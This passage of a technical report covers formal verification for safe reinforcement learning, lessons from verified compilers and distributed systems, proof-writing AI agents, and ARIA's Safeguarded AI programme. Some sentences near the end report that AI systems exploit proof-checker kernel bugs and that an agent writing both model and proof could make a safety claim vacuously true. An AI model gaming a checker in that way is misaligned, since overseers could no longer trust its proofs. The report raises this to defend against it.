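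Two of the eight networks were safe: those for pilots whose previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 counterexample regions each, and listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the pilot is already following an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then issues an advisory to descend at that rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

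When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial analysis found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe in level flight. The exact test was needed to establish safety in the "do not climb" case, because the approximation alone had produced false counterexamples.

The number of regions is a poor guide to how often a pilot would receive bad advice, because a region may be tiny or contain only encounters that almost never happen. A later advisory might also resolve some of these encounters, as with the original tables. Still, each region contains an encounter in which the network violated a condition that some other advisory would have met.

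Another case study by Teuber and colleagues is better evidence that a controller can test well and still be unsafe. They trained a network to steer an airship in randomly varying wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the state space, because it couldn't cope with certain unlikely gusts. They report discovering this only through verification. However, they trained and tested the network themselves, and a team that searched specifically for bad gusts might also have found the problem.

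The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU neurons, and verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. That size is enough for some compact controllers, but networks that process camera images are far larger. The network must also be verified again whenever further training changes it, whereas a monitor works with any network.

#### Training a network that is easy to verify

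Wu and colleagues include verification in training. They first train a controller that is verifiably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. At each stage they record the starting regions from which the controller comes close to an accident and continue to train on them. If one network can't cover every starting state, they train more networks for the remaining states and choose one network at the start of each run.

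The table shows the number of steps for which the researchers could verify every starting state, alongside the highest number for any of six other safe learning methods. It makes the same comparison for reward.

| Task | Steps verified | Best of the other methods | Reward | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
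| Quadrotor in 2D, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The difference in the first row is smaller than it looks, because the count ends as soon as one starting region fails verification. One of the other methods was verifiably safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting regions. The difference is much larger in the 3D task, where the best other method was verifiably safe for 15 steps from only 41.1% of the starting regions.

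Full episodes lasted 500 steps. Wu and colleagues tested each task from ten million sampled starting states and found no accidents. They acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant. The environment model was a neural network that approximated the equations of motion, so the proof also depends on how well that network matches the real system.

#### An earlier compromise

Verifying a large network after every update would be too slow. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces REVEL, which pairs a neural network with a simple piecewise-linear backup controller. The network acts whenever the worst-case result of its action stays within the backup controller's invariant. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. REVEL periodically builds a new backup controller that imitates what the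 network has learned, and automatically finds an invariant for it. The safe region can therefore change during learning, although the network itself is never verified. In the paper's experiments, this produced better policies than a backup controller that never changed.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Time covered | States | What people must supply | When the work happens | What checks the result |
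|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving in dL | unlimited | continuous | equations, constraint and often an invariant | before training, plus a quick test at each step | the small core of KeYmaera X and arithmetic software |
| Shield from a game | unlimited | finite, up to billions | every possible transition | before training, plus a lookup at each step | the program that solves the game |
| Probabilistic shield | usually a fixed number of steps | finite | transition probabilities and a threshold | before training, plus a lookup at each step | a probabilistic model checker |
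| Reachability analysis | a fixed number of steps, or unlimited if the sets stop growing | continuous | equations and limits on disturbances | before use, or at each step as a filter | reachability software |
| Control barrier function | unlimited | continuous | equations and a function h | verifying h before training, plus a small optimisation at each step | a theorem prover, a network verifier or a written proof |
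| Simulated backup policy | unlimited | continuous, ten variables tested | exact equations and a small safe set | training the backup policy, plus a simulation at each step | written proofs and the simulation software |
| dL proof with network verification | unlimited | continuous, up to 270 neurons tested | a proved dL model and a trained network | after training, and again after each change | KeYmaera X for the model, a network verifier for the rest |
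| Training for a verified horizon | 15 to 80 steps | continuous | a neural network that models the environment | during training | a network verifier |

Most of these routes don't count as verifiably safe reinforcement learning under this report's definition, because no small checker confirms every step of the argument. They still provide real guarantees. A correctly computed shield keeps the drone away from the building in every run its model allows, even if no one has verified the program that computed it. But the trusted base then includes that whole program.

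Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four ways such a program can go wrong. It may have ordinary bugs, use a subtly incorrect algorithm, round numbers badly, or rely on outside software that has errors. They have the program produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

For example, the certificate can show that an agent can keep the probability of an accident low by giving each state a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for an accident. The checker confirms that every other state has an action for which the average number at the next step is no higher than the state's own. Suppose a state has the number 0.05, and one of its actions causes an accident with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a state with the number 0.04. The average is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0496, so the state passes.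 If every state passes, each number is an upper limit on the smallest accident probability achievable from its state.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a verified checker from the proof. The checker applies to the kind of probabilities shields use, so those probabilities could be machine-checked without anyone verifying an entire model checker. A shield from a game is even easier to certify, because anyone can confirm from the drone's table that {1, 2} excludes the building and that each cell in the set has an action that keeps the drone in the set.

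These routes make the most sense when a finite model describes the problem well, as it does for a robot that moves between marked squares in a warehouse. Once an engineer has written such a model, a program can find the largest safe region without anyone having to guess an invariant. Using KeYmaera X here would take more effort and might give a stricter constraint. The engineer still has to get the model right, because a transition missing from a shield's model is as harmful as a wrong equation in a theorem.

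Theorem proving has an advantage when the numbers change, because a general proof like the one about the train still holds. A shield is computed for one particular model, so if the brakes wear or the drone carries a heavier package, someone has to update the model and recompute the shield.

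## What verified software teaches about the limits of a proof

Engineers had machine-checked proofs for compilers and operating systems before anyone did for learning agents. Others have since searched some of that software for bugs, and their results show where a proved system can still fail.

### A compiler tested with random programs

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves the meaning of the source program, a property called semantic preservation. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers.

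Researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for results that differed from the majority's. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In the open-source compilers GCC and LLVM, 23 of the bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

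Six similar bugs in CompCert were in the front end, which processes the source code before the proved stages begin. One affected a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The function should return 1, because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1. The version CompCert compiled returned 0, the result of treating −1 as a large positive number.

Another problem was in the proof's model of the PowerPC processor. Certain instructions can only hold an offset between −32,768 and 32,767. The model left out this limit, and CompCert generated an offset of −44,432. The proof was valid for the model, but the model didn't match the real processor. The assembler, a separate program that runs after the compiler, rejected the code, so the mistake did no harm.

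Csmith can't generate every kind of program (it leaves out floating-point numbers and recursion, for example), but it found bugs in every other compiler's middle end, where most optimisation happens. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's, despite about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to these findings.

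According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), seL4 was the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a full proof that its C code, roughly 10,000 lines, meets its specification. That proof, published in 2009, covered only the C code, and Yang and colleagues point out that an incorrect compiler could undermine it. Later proofs also cover the compiled program but still assume that the processor works as described.

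### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reviewing and testing the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs. The proofs covered the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree, and none of the bugs was in that part. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users.

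Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Verdi's servers erased their old backup before writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's servers accepted the same network packet twice, which let an old value overwrite a newer one. Another Verdi bug was in code generated from a verified function. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

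Two bugs were in specifications. Applications generally expect a server to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail because the condition it tested was always true at that point.

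The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the line with the number of errors. If the underlying prover had crashed, that number could be zero, and the crash message came after it, so the build program could accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The serious tool bugs were all outside the part of the verifier that does the reasoning, but the researchers had not set out to test that part.

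Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of tests for these weak points. The tests repeat or reorder network packets and interrupt disk writes, and they detect 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the proved code.

### A verified compression library

More recently, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. One of the main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

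In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. The post's author removed the proofs and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't assume it was correct. The agent then ran the code almost 106 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

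The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If a file specified 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, but the program could write far more. The second bug was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which had no proofs. The code relied on the size stated in the file, so a 156-byte file with a stated size in exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

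### The same weak points in a learning agent

In all these cases, the proved code held up well, and the bugs were in what surrounded it. A learning agent behind a proved monitor has similar weak points:

| Part of the guarantee | Failure around verified software | Possible counterpart in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests | The proved formula is true even for a car that never brakes |
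| Environment model | CompCert's processor model left out a limit | The brakes are weaker than the equations assume |
| Prover | A crashed prover counted as a success | The arithmetic software gives a wrong answer |
| Monitor | CompCert's front end mistranslated a comparison | An engineer copies the constraint into Python incorrectly |
| Compiled code | Verdi's generated code ran out of memory | The next decision comes later than T |
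| Sensors | Chapar's servers applied an old packet again | The monitor uses an outdated camera image |

### A formula that is true for the wrong reason

Hunt and colleagues introduce differential dynamic logic with an example called "Hello, World", in which a moving point must avoid a stationary obstacle. With small corrections to the notation, it is:

```
SB(a)  ≡  2B(x − o − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)
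init   ≡  SB(−B) ∧ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ ε > 0
ctrl   ≡  a := * ; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ SB(a))
plant  ≡  {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
safe   ≡  x − o > ε
```

The point is at x, the obstacle is at o, and ε is a margin for perception errors. SB(a) is the look-ahead constraint for an acceleration a. The formula to prove is init → [{ctrl; t := 0; plant}*] safe.

The mistake is in the direction of travel. According to `safe`, x is greater than o, so the point has the obstacle behind it. Since v is never negative, x can only increase, and the point is driving away from the obstacle. The formula is therefore true, but braking has nothing to do with it. The safety property can serve as its own loop invariant:

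1. When a = −B, the last term of SB(a) is zero, so SB(−B) means that 2B(x − o − ε) > v². Since v² is at least zero and B is positive, x − o > ε holds at the start.
2. While the point moves, x − o changes at the rate v. This rate is never negative, so x − o never decreases, whatever the acceleration.
3. The invariant implies `safe` because the two are identical.

The proof doesn't depend on how the controller picks a, so the formula is still true if a designer deletes SB(a) from `ctrl`. The guard can even prevent the point from accelerating away from the obstacle. For example, when the point is moving at 20 m/s and is 45 metres beyond the margin, with A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.5 as before, SB(2) fails because it requires 450 to be greater than 543.5.

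This slip is in an illustration and doesn't affect Hunt and colleagues' results, because their experiments with moving vehicles and robots used other models, which earlier work had verified. But KeYmaera X could not have caught the error, because the formula is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for a branch of cryptography, warns that a misstated theorem can pass a proof checker "while establishing nothing".

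#### Deleting the guard to test the formula

Fonseca and colleagues recommend negative testing, in which engineers deliberately break the code and check that the proof fails. Their tool disables random pieces of a program. It took an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function, to rediscover the gap in IronFleet's specification. A model like "Hello, World" has so few guards that an engineer can delete each one by hand.

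If the engineer deletes the guard from the train formula, the proof correctly fails in the case for acceleration. In "Hello, World", a proof still exists without the guard, so the guard isn't needed for safety. Finding that proof may require a new invariant, though, because SB(−B), the natural choice for the original proof, can fail without the guard if A is greater than B. A collision in a run without the guard therefore shows that the guard matters, but a failed rerun of the old proof does not.

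Engineers can also try to prove that the danger exists. Without its guard, a train can accelerate past the place where it must stop, so the formula "some run reaches an unsafe state" should be provable. In "Hello, World", the formula can't be proved because no run brings the point closer to the obstacle. Fonseca and colleagues used a similar check on IronFleet, proving that its specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. This confirmed that the specification did not rule out repeated execution.

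Replacing x − o with o − x throughout corrects the direction, so the point approaches the obstacle and the guard matters, but the formula is then false. SB(a) has the same fault as the earlier guard that let a car brake too gently near a standstill. The wrong direction hides this fault in the published version, but an attempt to prove the corrected formula would fail because of it.

Fonseca and colleagues observe that a verified component can violate its proved property only if the implementation has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching bug that conceals it. They give this as a reason verified components are so reliable. "Hello, World" has such a pair in five lines, so these matching bugs can occur even in a very small model.

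#### Reading the specification

Neither check helps if the designer has left something out altogether, such as pedestrians. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. It lists a correct proof of a wrong specification as a remaining risk, and human review as the defence.

*Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs about software libraries that typically run to about 600,000 lines and need essentially no manual review. Reviewers do need to check the theorem statements, because a proof establishes only what its theorem states. The models in this report take up less than a page, so a careful reader can check every line. A second reader who didn't write the model is more likely to notice an error, such as the car facing the wrong way.

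### Whether to trust the prover

In 2012, Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list how reliable proof assistants like Isabelle were. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, replied that he had never seen work spoilt by a prover that accepted false theorems, but had often seen it spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or "proofs of irrelevant properties". "Hello, World" is an example of a proof of an irrelevant property.

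KeYmaera X has more protection here than its small core provides. In 2017, Bohrer and others formalised differential dynamic logic in both Isabelle and Coq, another proof assistant, and proved that its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This rules out a mistake in the logic itself, but not in the KeYmaera X code that implements it.

Lean, which also relies on a small kernel, had two such mistakes in July 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July report a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker, Nanoda, accepted it.

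Kumar's forged proof exploited unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and Nanoda. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, according to Lean's notes (2026) for the release that fixed the kernel. Nanoda's developers had only recently fixed the bug that the proof exploited there. Checking a proof with two programs still makes an accidental error much less likely to survive, but someone who knows of a bug in each can get past both.

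Someone had to construct these false proofs deliberately, and an engineer proving a braking constraint is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. Paulson's view therefore still seems right for proofs written in good faith. It is less reassuring when the proof comes from a person or AI system that benefits if it is accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs and that this would "keep happening".

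In KeYmaera X, the external arithmetic software is probably a bigger concern than the core. Programs like Mathematica are enormous and don't normally produce a proof that a small checker could confirm.

Another problem is that many programs that verify neural networks calculate with rounded numbers. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶, so subtracting 10¹⁶ again leaves 0 instead of 1. A verifier whose bounds depend on such a sum can declare an unsafe network safe, and researchers have built networks that cause this error. Verifiers can avoid it by calculating with intervals, as controller monitors do, but their bounds are then looser.

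### From the formula to running code

Engineers still have to put the controller monitor into the agent's software, which Fulton and Platzer did by hand. In the VSRL README, IBM describes an interface that can use monitors directly as text, but adds that translating constraints into Python by hand "is often necessary".

KeYmaera X writes the square of v as `v^2`, but in Python the symbol `^` compares the binary digits of two whole numbers, so `20^2` is 22. Suppose an engineer copies the condition `v^2 <= 2*B*gap` into Python unchanged. At 20 m/s with B = 5 and a gap of 35 metres, the correct comparison is 400 ≤ 350, which is false. Python instead evaluates 22 ≤ 350, which is true, so the condition allows the car to continue even though it can no longer stop in time. With decimal speeds Python would report an error, and a single test at a known speed would reveal the mistake. A misplaced bracket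 or an outdated value of B could be harder to notice.

The translated code also has to run as written. *The Prover Is the Judge* notes that its proofs are about source code, while the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example of how compiled code can differ from its logical definition. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits combined the two results into a contradiction and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it in a few lines. This works only if the user lets compiled code take part in the proof, and Lean then lists the compiler among the proof's assumptions.

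VeriPhy, the pipeline that Bohrer and colleagues built, closes most of the gap between a proved model and the running controller. It derives the monitors from a model proved in KeYmaera X, replaces exact real numbers with intervals that a processor can handle, and translates the result into machine code with the verified compiler for the CakeML language. Proofs in Isabelle and a third prover, HOL4, connect these steps, so the safety result holds for the machine code. An unverified controller, such as a learning agent, can propose actions, and a proved fallback replaces any that the monitor rejects. The pipeline still relies on the processor, the sensors and motors, and an accurate environment model.

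Timing can also break the guarantee, because the car needs its next decision within T seconds. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made servers crash or hang, and a hang in a car's software could delay that decision. Suppose the car accelerates from 20 m/s with a gap of exactly 54.35 metres, the smallest that the look-ahead constraint allows. If the software takes 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5 to reach its next decision, the car needs about 60.3 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The monitor's formula takes almost no time to evaluate, but if a neural network has to process camera images first, that may take much longer.

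Old data has a similar effect. At 20 m/s, a camera image that is 0.2 seconds old makes a stationary obstacle seem 4 metres further away than it is. Engineers can include this delay in ε if they know the longest possible delay. They could also test the connection between camera and monitor the way Fonseca and colleagues tested the shim layers, by delaying, repeating and dropping images.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

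The definition of the C language fixes what a program means. That definition is complicated (the 1999 standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined), and people make mistakes when they formalise it, as they did with the PowerPC's offsets. But the right answer is written down, so once somebody noticed the missing limit on the offsets, the CompCert developers could look it up and add it. The correction applies to every processor of that type.

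No document determines how much grip a road has, and a braking equation that is accurate on a dry road may be false after rain.

Software engineers can also often change a program's environment to better match what the proof assumes. When Fonseca and colleagues reported that Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, the developers suggested switching to a different network protocol or adding acknowledgements. Either change would bring the network closer to the one the proof assumed. Car makers have less control over the environment, since they can fit better brakes but can't stop pedestrians from stepping into the road.

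CompCert's record is therefore good evidence that a machine-checked proof eliminates the errors it covers, but it doesn't justify expecting an equally low failure rate from a proved car. A compiler takes in text and produces text, so a proof can cover most of what can go wrong with it. For a car, much more of the danger comes from weather, worn parts and other people, about which a proof has to make assumptions. Those assumptions are also harder to test. Yang and colleagues could run a million random programs in a week and a half on 20 computers, but finding out how a car brakes on wet leaves requires physical tests.

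## What proofs cost and how far they reach

Before engineers can test a braking equation on a wet road, they have to write the equation, state what counts as safe and prove that a constraint is sufficient. For one car and one obstacle, all of this fits on a page. Larger systems take far more work. Specialists spent years on the proof of the seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann writes that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size".

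### Why proofs need people

No program can decide, for every hybrid program, whether it is safe. With only assignments, tests and a loop, a hybrid program can carry out any computation a computer can. Suppose an engineer defines the unsafe state as the one in which the computation has finished. A tool that could decide whether every hybrid program is safe could then decide whether any computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

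This means that no tool will always succeed, though a proof about a particular car may still be possible. The hard part is usually finding the loop invariant.

According to *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), engineers are good at listing a controller's possible actions and describing its overall shape, but they find it much harder to work out exactly when each action is safe, and most initial designs need fixing before a proof succeeds.

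A new environment also needs a new model. The constraint for a car approaching a parked lorry doesn't cover pedestrians. Hunt and colleagues reduce the work by modelling only what matters for safety, so a cleaning robot needs equations for the obstacles but not for the mess. They still assume somebody supplies a correct model. They consider this reasonable where engineers already have accurate equations, as they often do in traditional control.

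Reachability analysis can avoid the search for an invariant. But Mitsch notes that its overestimates of the reachable states grow over time, which in practice limits guarantees to seconds at most. That is too short to cover much of a flight of several hours.

Almost all the work is in the design, because once the proof is finished, a controller monitor needs only a little arithmetic at each step to use it. Several research groups are trying to automate parts of the design.

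### Leaving the constraint blank

CESAR is a program that finds the constraint and the invariant itself. The engineer supplies the equations, the possible actions and the safety property, and leaves the rest blank. For the train, with the blanks written as I, G₁ and G₂, the formula is:

```
(A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ I) →
    [(((?G₁ ; a := A) ∪ (?G₂ ; a := −B)) ; Plant)*] (x < e)
```

Setting I to "false" trivially makes the formula true, because no run can start. CESAR therefore looks for the most permissive solution, which has the largest set of states I from which the train can stay safe forever, and then the weakest guards that keep the train in that set. At least one guard must be true in every state in I, so the controller always has an action.

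CESAR treats the problem as a game. One player accelerates or brakes to try to keep the train safe. The other decides how long the train moves before the next decision, up to T, and how many decisions there are. The best possible I contains exactly the states from which the first player can always win. A train's computer can't evaluate that definition directly, because the game can have any number of rounds.

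CESAR avoids this by restricting the first player's options. In the simplest version, the player picks one action and keeps to it forever. For the train, this action is braking. Braking again at every decision is the same as braking continuously, so the loop can be removed. Quantifier elimination then gives I, which matches the train's loop invariant from earlier except for a strict inequality. To find G₁, CESAR computes when a cycle of acceleration leaves the train in a state that satisfies I, which gives the look-ahead constraint. G₂ is "true" because the train may always brake.

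A state that is safe in the restricted game is also safe in the real one, because the real controller has every option the restricted one has. But a state that is safe in the real game may not be safe in the restricted one. In one benchmark, a robot moves through a corridor at a constant speed V and can only go left or down. The corridor ends at a wall on the left, and a second corridor leads down shortly before the wall. A robot that only goes left hits the wall, and one that goes down too early hits the side of the corridor.

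When CESAR allows one change of action, it finds that the robot can go left and then turn down, as long as VT, the farthest the robot can travel between decisions, is less than the width of the corridors. Suppose the corridors are 1 metre wide and the robot decides every half second. At 1.5 m/s it travels at most 0.75 metres between decisions, so it will always get a chance to turn while level with the opening. At 3 m/s it travels up to 1.5 metres and may miss the opening.

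Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems, using a laptop. KeYmaera X then checked every result.

| Problem | Time to find the constraint | Time to check it | Shown to be the most permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 s | 9 s | yes |
| Sled | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| Intersection | 49 s | 44 s | yes |
| Parachute | 46 s | 8 s | no |
| Curvebot | 26 s | 9 s | no |
| Coolant | 49 s | 20 s | yes |
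| Corridor | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| Power station | 26 s | 17 s | yes |

The last three needed at least one change of action. The parachute and Curvebot problems have equations that CESAR can't solve exactly, so it used differential invariants, which can make the result stricter than necessary. CESAR found all the constraints automatically, but the researchers did the tests for the last column by hand.

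The times are short partly because the problems are small. The computation required for quantifier elimination still limits what CESAR can handle. One benchmark had not finished after 20 minutes, but it took 26 seconds once the researchers added a step that simplifies formulas along the way. CESAR also considers only strategies that eventually settle on one action, so it can miss the safe states of a car that must keep steering around a circular track at constant speed.

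CESAR deals only with safety. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can also handle goals the system has to reach, and combinations of the two. The successor attaches a formula to each point in the program, describing states from which the controller can still win. Suppose a controller has to keep a position x above zero, and one of its options lowers the velocity v by 1 before the system moves for an unknown length of time. The formula for that option is x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 1, because the velocity must not be negative afterwards. The paper also identifies a class of these formulas for which checking whether a controller complies takes only polynomial time, so the check can remain practical as problems grow.

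### Proofs written by AI agents

CESAR follows a fixed procedure, but AI agents can now write much longer proofs without one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. In September 2026, dozens of agents running the company's model Claude finished the proof in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and people helped with the mathematics only by occasionally telling them what to do next.

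The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded when they used a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which, so that each agent could find a useful one to prove. The work took about six billion output tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces. That output would cost about $240,000 at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists for its newer model, not counting the text the agents read.

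The time needed to formalise the theorem has since fallen further. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of it, and Anthropic reports that formalising it with the new model took 30 hours. The comparison with 11 days isn't entirely fair, because a complete proof was public by then.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reported an even larger proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 more significant departures from the published record. Experts had relied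 on these arguments for decades, so the errors are good evidence that a proof checker catches mistakes that careful people miss.

These results may not carry over to controllers, because in both cases the agents started from a proof that people had already published, whereas an engineer with a new controller may be trying to prove something false. But the proofs about cars and trains in earlier sections are much smaller, and agents have already proved properties of working software, including the compression library lean-zip. Proving a braking constraint probably won't remain expensive for long.

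### What cheap proofs leave to do

Suppose a team spends four weeks writing a model and a safety property, then twelve weeks proving the formula. If AI agents cut the proof to a day, the project shrinks from sixteen weeks to just over four. Even faster proving can't bring it below four, and almost all the remaining work is on parts that the proof doesn't check. Ammann expects the same shift, writing that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

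That remaining work can be slow. ARIA's public page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme describes a team that wants to use AI in pharmaceutical supply chains. To model those supply chains and find promising uses for AI, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

Fermat's Last Theorem avoids this problem because mathematicians had long agreed on what it says, and its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A separate program confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched that statement. No library contains a correct statement of what it means for a particular car to be safe on a particular road.

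When proofs take less work, some mistakes in a model become easier to find because engineers can run more checks like the guard deletion described for "Hello, World". Searching for the most permissive constraint would also expose the error in that example. The modeled point drives away from the obstacle, so the search would return a constraint that lets it accelerate in every state where it starts out safe. An engineer who reads that a vehicle may always accelerate is likely to notice that something is wrong.

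Leaving a pedestrian out of the model produces no such symptom, because the search would still return the usual look-ahead constraint, which looks sensible. AI could help by suggesting situations that the model leaves out, and Ammann's programme is funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Someone still has to decide whether the suggestions cover enough.

Who writes the formula also matters. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, argues that it is much harder for an AI system to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is right if a person sets the formula first. An agent that also writes the model could make the safety claim vacuously true, for example by including a test in the model that never succeeds. Teams that use agents to write proofs should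 therefore keep the model and the safety property under separate review.

### Extending the scheme to advanced AI

Dalrymple and others want to apply this kind of guarantee far beyond vehicles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The car-following formula has the same structure, with `plant` as the world model, `safe` as the specification and KeYmaera X as the verifier.

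The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure, and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that a system is safe, and regulators would not have to show that it is dangerous.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, set out to show that this could work. Its original plan was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". The programme has since changed course in several ways:

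- In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this went to tools for modelling and proof.
- ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the priority. Existing projects could run to completion.
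- By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI's effects.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put verified components, including seL4, into real systems such as a helicopter, and they withstood sustained attack by testers. Software also has the advantage, discussed in the previous section, that a program's meaning is written down. But the change means the newer programme is putting less into the physical systems where a wrong environment model is most likely to hurt someone. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

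### Harm that nobody can yet write down

The main objection to the wider proposal is that harm in open settings has no adequate formal model. A car collision can be defined by comparing two positions. For an AI system that gives medical advice to the public, a world model would have to predict which symptoms a patient leaves out, how the patient understands the answer and what they do next. Ammann proposes, as one kind of specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. Proving that the system stays below such a limit requires defining harm and modelling the patient both with and without the AI's advice.

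Making the model more general doesn't solve this. Engineers can account for uncertain brakes by modeling a range of braking rates, but if the range includes zero, they can't prove that a moving car is able to stop. Likewise, a model that allows a patient to react to advice in any way would be accurate, but they couldn't use it to prove any advice safe.

Proponents can reply that many valuable uses of AI are in bounded domains, where people already measure what matters. Ammann's examples include balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. Grid operators already keep the frequency within fixed limits, so a safety property can refer to the measured frequency. For such an automated system, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified as a whole. A learning agent with a proved monitor and fallback has the same design.

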